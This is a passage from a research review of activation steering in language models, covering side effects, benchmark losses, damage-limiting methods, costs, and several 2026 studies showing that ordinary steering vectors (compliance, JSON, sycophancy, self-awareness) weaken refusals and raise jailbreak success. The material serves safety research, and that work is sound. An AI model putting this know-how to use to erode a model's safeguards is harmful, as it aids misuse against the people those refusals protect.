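Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured side effects much more widely. They made a difference-in-means vector for each of 67 behaviours, from concision to disclosing uncertainty, on Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On each model, about 50 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were made for. The researchers steered with each of these at five strengths, all below the point where the text broke down, and had another language model score every reply on all 67 behaviours.

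Each vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours on average, depending on the model. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, while random vectors moved scores by about 0.007. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern in which many vectors made the model either more expansive or more terse, and traits such as initiative and depth of explanation changed too. Correcting flattery might therefore also make a chatbot explain less.

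The overlap between directions explains little of this. In the example with u and w, adding 5 units of either vector adds 1.5 along the other, so the effect is the same both ways. But when two behaviours affected each other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26% of cases. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. No measure of similarity between two vectors can predict that difference, because similarity is the same in both directions. The best such measure explained 23% of the variation in side effects.

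Ong and colleagues got better forecasts by estimating what later layers do to the push. Using ordinary unsteered text, they trained a matrix W that predicts activations a few layers further on, and a probe r that recognises each behaviour there. The forecast for steering with v is

(Wv) · r

The vector v describes how the steering enters the model, and r describes how the other behaviour shows up, so the predicted effect of steering one behaviour on another can differ from the reverse. Among the largest predicted side effects, the forecast got the sign right 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was worse at predicting size. A provider could use the forecast to decide what to test first, but would still need to run the tests.

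A second language model's scores agreed closely with the first's, but human raters confirmed the ordering on only four of 15 headline behaviours. Users may therefore not notice some of the measured side effects.

Some side effects are beneficial. Yang and colleagues found that a composite of eleven side effects generally grew with steering strength, but that some weak vectors improved scores unrelated to the target. Reversing the vector removed or reversed the gain, which would be expected from overlap between concepts rather than from random disturbance.

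### Losses on benchmarks

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested how much ability a model loses when steering changes its style. They used Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. Given a plain description of a behaviour, it finds SAE features that distinguish examples of that behaviour and chooses a value for each feature. They steered Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights towards 14 behaviours, such as being funny or diplomatic, while the models reasoned through 171 MMLU questions. Another language model scored the replies for behaviour and coherence, each out of 5.

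| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no correction | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B, no correction | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
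| Llama 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points on the smaller model and 12 on the larger one. The prompt didn't lower accuracy, but it raised the larger model's behaviour score by only 0.02, so the table doesn't compare the two methods at the same level of behaviour change. Auto Steer relies on SAE features, which were among the less effective ways to steer in AxBench, so other kinds of steering may do less harm.

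The losses depended heavily on the behaviour. Accuracy on the 8-billion-weight model was still 60.8% when Auto Steer made it concise, but 32.2% when it made the model humorous and 24.7% when it made the model "educational and accessible". Guessing among four options would give 25%. Some of the drop may not be lost knowledge, because Sprejer and colleagues counted a reply as wrong if it had no properly marked answer, and incoherent replies often had none.

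Other studies report much smaller losses on MMLU, but the test can miss severe damage. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with persona vectors for six traits, including sycophancy. For every trait except hallucination, MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths that made the text incoherent. In one example, they prompted Qwen to be humorous and asked how to recycle household items. Without steering, the reply scored 78 out of 100 for coherence. With the humour vector added, the score fell to 46 at a strength of 1, 11 at 1.5 and 2 at 2, where the model mostly repeated the word "like".

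The way a test collects answers probably explains part of the difference. Sprejer and colleagues had the models write out their reasoning, so garbled text could spoil the answer. A model that only has to choose a letter can still answer correctly when it can no longer write a coherent paragraph. Izawa and colleagues also tried perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to the unsteered model, and the instruction-following test IFEval. Perplexity did not reliably track the loss of coherence, and IFEval scores fell only after coherence had dropped.

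This makes it less reassuring that *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* found that accuracy on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, typically changed by less than 5%. One of its models scored only 22% on MMLU without steering, about what guessing would score, so steering could hardly lower it. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) also found that MMLU accuracy eventually falls as steering with a vector for "evil" gets stronger. According to *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, many papers on steering either do not measure lost performance or measure it in ways that understate it.

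Steering can affect knowledge and reasoning to different degrees. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steers models to judge whether an argument is valid regardless of whether its content is believable. The models stayed fluent at steering strengths of about 0.4 to 0.6 but became less fluent at 0.8 and above. Scores on factual subjects fell sharply, while scores on formal logic were often less affected, because the vector suppresses the meaning of the content. A vector against sycophancy could have a similar inherent side effect if it makes the model give less weight to what the user says, which often includes facts needed for the answer.

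Izawa and colleagues found that coherence fell later and more gradually when they suppressed a trait than when they amplified one. Most of these tests amplify a trait, for example by making a model evil or funny. A provider removing flattery is suppressing one, so it may be able to steer more strongly before coherence falls than those tests suggest.

### Steering that does less damage

One way to limit the damage is to train the model to tolerate steering, as KL-then-steer does. Several recent methods instead modify the steering intervention and leave the model's weights unchanged.

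Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, look for the push that disturbs other activations least. Their method, COAST, rescales the activation h to length 1 and looks for a new activation x, also of length 1, with a chosen component along the steering direction d. Many activations meet these conditions, and COAST picks the one that minimises

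(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

The matrix Σ comes from activations recorded on ordinary text. It gives more weight to changes along directions that the model uses heavily.

For example, let h = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and d = (1, 0, 0), and suppose the new component along d has to be 0.6. To keep the total length at 1, the other two numbers have to shrink. The simple rotation Slerp shrinks both by a fifth and gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). Now suppose the model uses the second direction so heavily that changes along it count nine times as much as changes along the third. The damage outside d is then 9 × 0.12² + 0.16² ≈ 0.155. Moving to about (0.6, 0.57, 0.56) has the same effect along d but reduces the damage to 9 × 0.03² + 0.24² ≈ 0.066.

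The tests covered four models with 3 to 14 billion weights and six small benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics. The researchers steered the models to stop refusing requests and measured how often this succeeded. On Gemma 2 9B, plain addition lowered benchmark performance by 10 to 20% at success rates of 30 to 40%. With COAST, accuracy stayed close to the unsteered model's, and across the four models it was up to 20% higher than with plain addition at the same success rate. COAST slowed the models by 0.9 to 4%.

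Almost all of this benefit seems to come from keeping the activation's length fixed, which Slerp also does. Averaged over all strengths, COAST's accuracy differed from Slerp's by at most about 0.3 percentage points, and COAST was slightly less accurate on two of the four models. A provider could probably use Slerp, the simpler rotation, and lose very little accuracy.

Izawa and colleagues avoided steering the residual stream directly. It carries everything the model has computed so far, so they expected steering there to amplify a lot of unrelated material. They measured how much each attention head contributed to the persona vector. In both Qwen and Llama, three heads in a single layer dominated, and they were the same three for nearly every trait. Switching them off in Qwen made the model express a prompted persona much less but did not reduce its coherence or its MMLU score.

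They then compared steering these heads with steering the residual stream. To test sycophancy, they used a system prompt to make the model flatter the user, then subtracted the vector. They scored each method out of 100 for how far it suppressed the trait while keeping coherence at 80 or above. On one version of this score, steering the heads scored 90.1 on Qwen and 90.6 on Llama, compared with 73.2 and 42.2 for steering the usual place in the residual stream. This fits Genadi and colleagues' finding that attention heads were the best place to steer against giving in to pushback. But sycophancy caused by a prompt may be easier to remove than sycophancy learned in training. In Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, the relevant heads were also spread over several layers, which would make them harder to isolate in larger systems.

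Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, go further and change at most 100 individual numbers. Their method, AUSteer, compares pairs of good and bad answers and picks the numbers that are most consistently higher, or lower, in the good ones. It then multiplies each number by a factor instead of adding a fixed amount. If a number is higher in 90% of the good answers and the overall strength is 0.5, the factor is 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45.

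Without steering, Llama 2 7B answered 70.5% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Steering whole attention heads raised this to 73.7%, and steering one well-chosen activation value raised it to 74.5%. Changing some other values in the same head made the model worse, so a vector that changes all of them combines helpful and harmful changes. Over five reasoning and mathematics tasks, the best version of AUSteer raised Gemma 2 9B's average accuracy from 78.2% to 84.0%, while CAA raised it to 81.1%.

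AUSteer made these gains on the tasks the steering was meant to improve, so they don't show that it has fewer side effects. Changing fewer numbers doesn't necessarily reduce side effects, since one number can affect many abilities. Yang and colleagues class AUSteer as an untrained method, and untrained methods generally did worse than trained ones in their comparison.

### Several corrections at once

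A provider that corrects sycophancy one month and long-windedness the next would then be running two vectors together. Small side effects can accumulate even if the vectors' effects simply add up. Five corrections that each lower the same trait by 0.2 points on Ong and colleagues' scale would together lower it by one point.

The effects of steering may not be additive. Much work on steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents high-level concepts as directions. On this view, lengthening a vector strengthens its concept, and adding two vectors combines their concepts. Hewitt (2026) built counterexamples to both claims in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

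Hewitt trained a single vector to steer for four tasks, one of which was writing replies with a negative tone. At each of four strengths, the vector steered for only one task, a different one each time. In another experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered well for their own task, but their sum steered for a third, unrelated task.

This is possible because the layers after the steered one are nonlinear. Let F be the function these layers compute together, so that steering produces F(h + αv). The effect of adding 2v need not be twice the effect of adding v, and the effect of adding v₁ + v₂ need not be the sum of their separate effects. A vector has thousands of adjustable numbers, which gives training enough freedom to find inputs where F behaves very differently.

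An engineer therefore can't predict from a vector's direction what it will do at an untested strength, or assume that the sum of two harmless vectors is harmless. Even two vectors at right angles, which would not interfere in the example with u and w, could interact inside F.

Hewitt trained these vectors to break the rule, so the experiments prove that such vectors exist but don't show how common they are or whether vectors found in the usual way behave like this. Hewitt anticipates the objection that the trained vectors are unnatural. He replies that an average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is an odd object too, and that trained vectors generally steer better. The objection needs a precise definition of "natural" that can be shown to exclude the counterexamples. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be linear.

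Ong and colleagues found that the effects of their difference-in-means vectors grew in a nearly straight line with steering strength, within the range where the text remained sound. But exceptions do occur without anyone training for them. At high strength, the vector for eagerness to use tools switched the 35-billion-weight model to a different behaviour. There is less evidence about adding vectors together, though Hewitt cites two earlier studies that had difficulty getting several to work at once.

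Ordinary vectors may also work without representing the concepts they are named after. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke down steering vectors for 950 concepts on Gemma 2 2B into SAE features. The feature for the concept itself was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no more often than chance. Imperfect SAE features and labels may partly explain this result. Still, a vector that reduces sycophancy in tests doesn't necessarily represent sycophancy in the model, and an engineer who assumes it does may mispredict how it will combine with other vectors.

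How much testing this requires depends on how the provider applies its corrections. If it always runs the same ten vectors at fixed strengths, it can test them together as one change. If each vector switches on only for certain requests, as in conditional steering, there are 1,013 possible combinations of two or more, and testing the vectors one at a time would cover none of them.

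## Effects on refusals and resistance to misuse

Companies train chatbots to refuse to help with crimes and other serious harm. If a model represents refusal as a direction in activation space, a vector for an unrelated trait can overlap with it, just as candour could overlap with coldness in the earlier example. A provider correcting a harmless fault could then unknowingly make the model easier to misuse. The overlap can also help, as when Lu and colleagues' capping lowered the rate of harmful responses.

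### Attack success under nine ordinary vectors

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tests CAA vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, corrigibility, hallucination and self-awareness. None is explicitly about refusal. The researchers steered the open-weight models Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 3 to 32 billion weights. They gave the models the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a standard test set, first as written and then combined with each of two simple, well-known attacks. Another language model judged the replies.

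On harmful requests without an attack, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. Under attack, some vectors raised it by more than 30 points. The largest rise was 57 points and the largest fall was 50. In the paper's opening example, Qwen 14B complied with 4% of harmful requests without steering or an attack, and with 80% when the researchers combined a self-awareness vector with a simple attack. The attack must account for part of that 76-point increase, since steering never added more than 57 points.

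These results are mostly encouraging for a provider that wants to reduce sycophancy. Steering towards sycophancy generally made the models easier to attack, and subtracting the vector had roughly the opposite effect. The drawback is that subtracting it would probably also lead to more refusals of harmless requests. The researchers compared these false refusals for two other vectors on the Qwen models. They became rarer with the self-awareness vector, which raised attack success, and much more common with a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which lowered it.

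Some effects were less predictable. For example, a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made a model harder to attack.

### Overlap with the direction for refusal

The paper attributes these results to how much each vector overlaps with a direction, found in earlier research, that largely governs whether a model refuses. The team measured this overlap as cosine similarity for each of the nine vectors. Attack success rose with vectors that pointed partly against the refusal direction and fell with vectors that pointed partly along it. Under one of the two attacks, this similarity explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors on every model except the smallest Qwen, which did follow the pattern under the other attack and on plain requests. Each fit uses only nine vectors, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

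Even a small overlap with the refusal direction can matter. On Qwen 32B, the fitted line has a slope of −193, so a vector with a similarity of −0.1 to that direction would raise attack success by about 19 more points per unit of steering strength than a vector at right angles to it. On Llama 2 7B, where the slope is −36.5, the difference would be less than 4 points. The researchers conclude that larger models are more sensitive to this overlap. But the slope also depends on vector length, so longer vectors in the larger models could partly explain their steeper slopes.

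An engineer can calculate the similarity before steering anything, so it is a warning sign that's easy to check, but it doesn't catch everything. Overlap with one direction can't be the whole explanation, because reversing a vector doesn't always reverse its effect on safety. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B with vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. Averaged over the three, the success rate of one automated attack rose by 29.9 percentage points at a strength of 1.5 and by 23.6 points at −1.5. A provider therefore can't assume that subtracting a sycophancy vector is safe just because adding it is dangerous.

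### Vectors made from harmless data

Providers are more likely to steer a model to be useful than to be self-aware. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) consider a provider that does this while attackers can only send messages to the finished system. They made two vectors for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B using only harmless data. One was meant to reduce needless refusals, and the other to make the model answer in JSON, a common format for structured data.

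The JSON vector raised the share of correctly formatted answers by 6 to 13 percentage points, and the compliance vector reduced refusals of harmless requests on all three models. But the compliance vector also raised Llama 3's share of harmful replies from 2% to 38.5% when Xiong and colleagues tested it on 400 plainly harmful requests. It had lowered refusals of harmless requests only from 2% to 0%, so the provider would have gained very little.

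On Llama 2, the JSON vector raised the share of harmful replies from 0% to 11.5% without any attack. This is more surprising than the compliance vector's effect, because a vector that discourages refusals might be expected to increase harmful replies. Under an automated attack, the JSON vector raised the success rate from 77% to about 89%, and the compliance vector raised it to 95%. Two other attacks also succeeded more often with the JSON vector, by 4 and 6 percentage points, but Xiong and colleagues tested those on only 50 requests, so the differences amount to two and three extra successes and could be chance.

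Steering may reduce a safety margin inside the model. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal harmfulness score, w · h, is above 1. Adding αv to the activation h changes the score by α(w · v), whatever the request. If a harmful request scores 2.5 and an attack lowers that by 1.2, the score is 1.3 and the model still refuses. If steering lowers it by another 0.5, the score falls to 0.8 and the model answers. Neither change would have been enough alone. This would explain why steering that looks harmless on plain requests can make attacks much more effective.

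Two measurements fit this account. Steering changed the models' next-token probabilities most at the start of a reply, where a model usually begins to refuse or answer. And when Xiong and colleagues mapped activations from a late layer in two dimensions, about 60% of the harmful requests moved to the harmless side under either vector. The map is weaker evidence, because reducing thousands of dimensions to two can distort distances.

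### Safe on plain requests, weaker under attack

Standard safety checks can miss this kind of damage. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé III (2026) steered models to correct over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They tested five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion weights. To protect proper refusals, they included examples of them in the data used to build the vectors.

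They then tested the steered models on plain harmful requests and on 2,500 prompts that each combined a harmful request with a known jailbreak. The table gives the results for difference-in-means before and after steering.

| Model | Answers harmless requests that sound dangerous | Safe on plain harmful requests | Safe on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
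| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

Safety on jailbreaks, the third column of results, fell by 15 to 28 points on every model. A provider that looked only at the first two columns would probably approve most of these corrections. The other four methods also lowered safety on jailbreaks in all four models, and methods that corrected more over-refusal generally reduced resistance more. On Llama 3.1 8B, the worst method lowered the share of safe responses from 55% to 25%, which the paper describes in relative terms as a loss of up to 55%.

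Goyal and Daumé III looked for the reason in Qwen's activations and found that harmful requests with a jailbreak attached produced activations close to those of harmless requests. A vector that makes the model more likely to answer harmless-looking requests therefore affects disguised harmful ones too. They found a similar weakness when they steered models to rely on a supplied document over their own memory. The models used relevant documents better, but irrelevant or misleading ones also misled them more easily.

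### Side effects on sycophancy and other behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured side effects across a wider range of safety-related behaviours. They used five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to make the models refuse less, hallucinate less or show less social bias, and tested each steered model on 18 datasets. Making the models refuse less is a deliberate attack on their safeguards, which the researchers included to see what else would change. They also measured how sycophancy changed when they steered other behaviours, but did not steer sycophancy itself.

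Their summary measure, which they call entanglement, is the root mean square of the changes in all the behaviours they did not target:

entanglement = √(average of the squared changes)

If three scores change by +2, −2 and +10 points, the entanglement is √(108 / 3) = 6. Squaring keeps gains and losses from cancelling out, but it also makes improvements count as side effects.

Entanglement on reasoning tests was below 2 points. It was highest for moral and political judgements and for a group of social behaviours that includes sycophancy, favouritism towards brands and attempts to prolong a conversation. For these, it exceeded 10 points on Llama and was about 5 on the other two models. Making models refuse less also tended to make them more sycophantic. This fits the earlier finding that sycophancy vectors point partly against refusal, and it suggests that deferring to a user's opinion and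 complying with a harmful request may partly share a mechanism.

Steering against hallucination is closer to an ordinary correction. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama to stay closer to the text it was given, it became partly jailbroken, much more biased in its explicit statements and worse at moral judgements, even with conditional steering. Corrections for hallucination also shifted Gemma's political views to the left and Llama's to the right, so a provider can't rely on tests of a different model.

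Two precautions reduced the side effects. The first was to reject any setting that changed next-token probabilities on ordinary prompts by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. The second was conditional steering, which usually kept the intended effect with fewer side effects. It worked poorly for bias because questions about bias resembled ordinary prompts, so the condition switched steering on too often. A condition for sycophancy could have the same problem.

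### Removing the harmful part of a vector

If overlap with refusal causes the damage, the obvious remedy is to remove it. For a refusal direction r of length 1, the corrected vector is

v′ = v − (v · r)r

which is at right angles to r. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tests this remedy and finds that it typically removes only 15 to 25% of the change in attack success. On Qwen 14B, for example, the average change under one attack fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. The researchers offer two explanations. Refusal may depend on several directions, of which r is only one, and later layers may recreate the part that the engineer removed. One of Goyal and Daumé III's five methods also makes its vector perpendicular to proper refusal, and safety on jailbreaks still fell by 9 to 25 points.

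Li and Kasneci, who both worked on the first study, replaced the known refusal direction with one that they learned from data. They start with a random direction r, remove it from the steering vector by the same formula, and stretch the result back to the original length. Training then adjusts r while the model's weights stay fixed. It pursues three aims:

- On harmful requests, words typical of refusals should be at least as likely as in the unsteered model.
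- On prompts that bring out the steered trait, the model's next-token probabilities should stay close to those under the original vector.
- On harmless requests that sound dangerous, words typical of refusals should not become more likely.

The first aim is the main objective, and the other two act as limits. If S measures lost refusals, E the change in the intended effect and F the rise in false refusals, training minimises

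S + λ₁(E − ε₁) + λ₂(F − ε₂)

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are the largest values allowed for E and F. Whenever E or F exceeds its limit, training raises the corresponding weight λ, so the next steps mainly reduce that quantity. Once it is back within its limit, the weight falls and training can return to improving safety. Training each vector took 90 to 120 minutes on one graphics processor.

The table shows attack success averaged over three traits and seven test conditions at a strength of 1, with the worst case in brackets. The conditions are plain requests and six attacks, three of which were not used in training.

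| Setting | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

Removing the learned direction from the steering vectors made both Qwen models harder to attack than they were without steering, and made Llama almost as hard to attack as it was without steering. On average, the modified vectors changed the target trait 105% as much as the original vectors on Qwen 7B, 113% as much on Llama and 88% as much on Qwen 14B. False refusals did not rise on ordinary requests, and on requests that sound dangerous they were never more than 3.2 points higher than in the unsteered model.

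This result depends on the limits on E and F. When Li and Kasneci dropped both for the corrigibility vector on Llama, attack success fell slightly below its unsteered level, but false refusals rose by 50 points and the model became less corrigible than before. Even the full method leaves some damage at high strengths. With the same vector at a strength of 1.5, one attack still succeeded 12.5 points more often than on the unsteered model, compared with 47.2 points more often under the original vector.

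Li and Kasneci also tried a sycophancy vector on Qwen 7B. Adding it raised average attack success by 10.6 points but the sycophancy score by only 0.05 on a ten-point scale, so a vector can weaken safeguards even when it barely changes the behavior it targets. After they removed the learned direction, attack success was 5.5 points below the unsteered level. They did not report results for subtracting this vector, which a provider would do to reduce sycophancy.

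The direction to remove seems to need relearning for each steering vector. When Li and Kasneci averaged the directions learned for the other three traits and removed that average from the sycophancy vector, attack success was still 4.7 points above the unsteered level.

Safety results for a steered model can depend heavily on which attack is tested. A vector for shorter answers raised attack success by 8 points on average, but it raised success by 26.1 points under one attack and lowered it by 20.9 under another. A provider that tested only the second attack would have concluded that steering made the model safer. Removing the learned direction brought average attack success to 12.3 points below the unsteered level without making the answers longer.

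### Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards too

Fine-tuning carries these risks too, so they are not in themselves a reason to choose it over steering. Xiong and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a few malicious examples undid a model's safeguards, and fine-tuning on ordinary, useful data weakened them. They also cite a study of direct preference optimisation, the method Stickland and colleagues used against jailbreaks, which found that even training meant to teach refusal can backfire. The training widens the gap in likelihood between a preferred and a rejected response, but both can become less likely, and the lost probability can go to a response that means the opposite of the preferred one.

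Siu and colleagues likewise point to studies in which training on human feedback increased sycophancy and political bias and made models less truthful.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) connects steering with fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment occurs when narrow training makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. The researchers subtracted a base model's activations from those of a fine-tuned copy and steered with the difference. Steering spread misbehaviour to unrelated tasks, and in their qualitative comparisons the harmful replies were more actionable than those of fine-tuned models. So steering can carry over a fault from training, and may make it worse. But a provider correcting flattery would have little reason to build a vector from a misaligned model.

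None of these studies compares attack success after steering and after fine-tuning the same model for the same harmless correction, so it isn't clear which method weakens safeguards more. Steering is easier to undo, but a company that would run a full set of safety tests on a retrained model might treat a new steering vector as a minor settings change.

### Testing each steered configuration

Xiong and colleagues recommend treating any steering vector, even one derived from harmless data, like a software patch. They advise developers to test the model with and without steering before release, using automated attacks where appropriate, and to repeat the tests whenever the vector, the steered layers or the strength changes.

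A provider that has approved a vector at one strength should test it again before changing the strength, just as it would test a new vector. On plain harmful requests, the three vectors that Li and Kasneci tested on Llama raised attack success by an average of 0.4 points at a strength of 0.5, 8.0 points at 1 and 24.4 points at 1.5.

The tests should cover several kinds of attack and harmless requests that the steered model might refuse. Testing one vector at six strengths on 100 harmful requests under seven conditions would require 4,200 replies, not counting the repeated attempts that automated attacks make. Xiong and colleagues add that steering could affect truthfulness, bias, privacy and the priority a model gives to safety rules over formatting instructions.

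Goyal and Daumé III warn that tuning a vector on known jailbreaks may not protect against new ones. A provider can check for this by keeping some attacks out of the tuning, as Li and Kasneci did, and using them only to test the finished configuration.

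## What steering costs and who uses it in deployed systems

Papers often call steering cheap without giving a comparison. *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) argues that such claims are usually unfounded and points out that a short prompt also costs very little. A fair comparison has to separate the cost a correction adds to each reply from the one-off cost of building and testing it.

### Running costs on Qwen 3 32B

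Qwen 3 32B, the open-weight model used in several of the studies above, has 64 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 numbers. Producing a token requires about 64 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition for each of its roughly 32 billion weights.

Applying a steering vector at one layer takes only 5,120 additions per token, because the software can multiply the vector by α in advance. That is less than a ten-millionth of the model's computation. At two bytes per number, the vector takes up about 10 kilobytes.

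A corrective system prompt of 200 tokens uses more resources than steering, and how much more depends on caching. For every token it reads, the model stores keys and values, which are lists of numbers that attention uses to look up earlier tokens. Qwen 3 32B stores eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers each in each of its 64 layers, or 2 × 8 × 128 × 64 = 131,072 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the 200 tokens take up about 52 megabytes.

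Without caching between requests, the model has to process the 200-token corrective prompt again for each one, which takes 200 × 64 billion, or about 13 trillion, operations. Generating a 500-token reply takes about 32 trillion, so the prompt adds 40% to the computation if the user's message is short. It adds a much smaller percentage to the response time, because the model can process all 200 tokens at once but has to generate the reply one token at a time.

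A provider can avoid nearly all of this by computing the system prompt's keys and values once and reusing them for every conversation. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they don't change when the same system prompt opens every conversation. Each new token still has to attend to the 200 cached tokens, which takes 512 operations per cached token in each of the 64 attention heads in each of the model's 64 layers. The total is about 420 million operations, or 0.66% of the work of producing a token.

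LoRA falls in between. A rank-16 add-on to every weight matrix in every layer has about 134 million weights. It adds 0.42% to the computation if the provider keeps it separate from the original weights, and nothing if the provider merges it into them.

| Correction | Extra tokens to read per request | Extra operations per generated token | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector at one layer | 0 | 5,120 | 10 KB |
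| 200-token prompt, no caching | 200 | 420 million | 52 MB per conversation |
| 200-token prompt, cached | 0 | 420 million | 52 MB, shared |
| LoRA, kept separate | 0 | 268 million | 268 MB, shared |
| LoRA, merged | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cached prompt adds less than 1% to the computation, so the vector saves little even though it needs about 80,000 times fewer operations. This supports Wu's main point, but the note's figures for prompts are unreliable. For a 50-token prompt in a context of 16,384 tokens, the overhead is 0.0001% in the text, 0.008% in the table and 0.014% when calculated from the formula. The formula also seems to count only one attention head, while a 7-billion-weight model typically has 32. With all the heads and weights counted, a 400-token prompt in the same context adds about 1%, which is still small but well above the 0.06% in Wu's table.

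More elaborate steering can lose the advantage altogether. COAST's slowdown of up to 4%, for example, may exceed that of a cached prompt.

### The cost of finding, tuning and testing a vector

The one-off costs are larger and depend on how thorough the provider is. The table below assumes a modest project on the same model. The engineer builds a CAA vector from 500 pairs of 200-token texts, then tries it at eight layers and five strengths, generating 200 replies of 300 tokens for each setting. The alternative is a LoRA run with three passes over 2,000 examples of 500 tokens. Training takes about twice as much compute per token as running the model, because it also requires a backward pass through the layers. Either way, the provider then tests the result on 20,000 replies of 500 tokens, covering ability, refusals and attacks.

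| Step | Tokens processed | Operations (quadrillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting the vector | 200,000 | 13 |
| Choosing its layer and strength | 2.4 million | 154 |
| LoRA training | 3 million | 384 |
| Testing the finished correction | 10 million | 640 |

On these assumptions, extracting the vector is by far the cheapest step, and testing costs nearly four times as much as extraction and tuning combined. Other assumptions would change the numbers, but probably not the ranking, unless the provider tested very little. A LoRA model or a new prompt needs the same tests, but steering may need more rounds of them because a provider has to retest after each change of layer or strength. Hewitt urges researchers to rely on strong evaluations over intuitions about directions.

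Computation is only part of the cost of correcting a model. People also have to write the test questions, check that the automated grader is right, and read a sample of the replies. This labor costs about the same whichever method produced the correction.

Training takes longer than extraction, but not prohibitively so. Stickland and colleagues' DPO run took 50 minutes on a Llama 2 model. Qwen 3 32B has nearly five times as many weights, so a run of the same size would take roughly four hours on similar hardware, and might need more than one processor to hold the model. A company that can spend several days on testing gains little by saving four hours of training. The data may be a bigger obstacle, since a provider may not yet have two thousand good examples of a new fault.

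Steering with a vector takes more computation than prompting at first and less later. In this example, extracting and tuning the vector takes about 167 quadrillion operations. The vector then saves 420 million operations per generated token, so the savings make up for the initial computation after about 400 million tokens. A service that generates a million tokens a day would take more than a year to reach that point, and one as large as ChatGPT would take only hours. Even for the larger service, the saving is at most 0.66% of the computation, so a provider should choose whichever method corrects the fault better.

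Anthropic has published research on further reducing the work of finding a vector. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether vectors already in a model's weights can replace trained ones. The second step of each layer contains thousands of neurons (25,600 in Qwen 3 32B). Each neuron has a column in the layer's output matrix, like the columns that GPT-6 Astra edited, and adds that column to the residual stream in proportion to its activity. Shone and Dunlap therefore describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on and off.

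A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons in open-weight models, using the passages that activated each neuron most, automated descriptions of it, and its contribution to the output. Steering with the selected neurons worked about as well as trained methods and required no labelled examples. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled data.

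An old objection to using neurons is that a single one often responds to several unrelated things. A companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, adds the same name, "John", in response to both John the Evangelist and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. Ready-made vectors would spare a provider much of the work of collecting examples, but not the testing, which accounts for most of the cost.

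### Golden Gate Claude and the hidden limits on Fable 5

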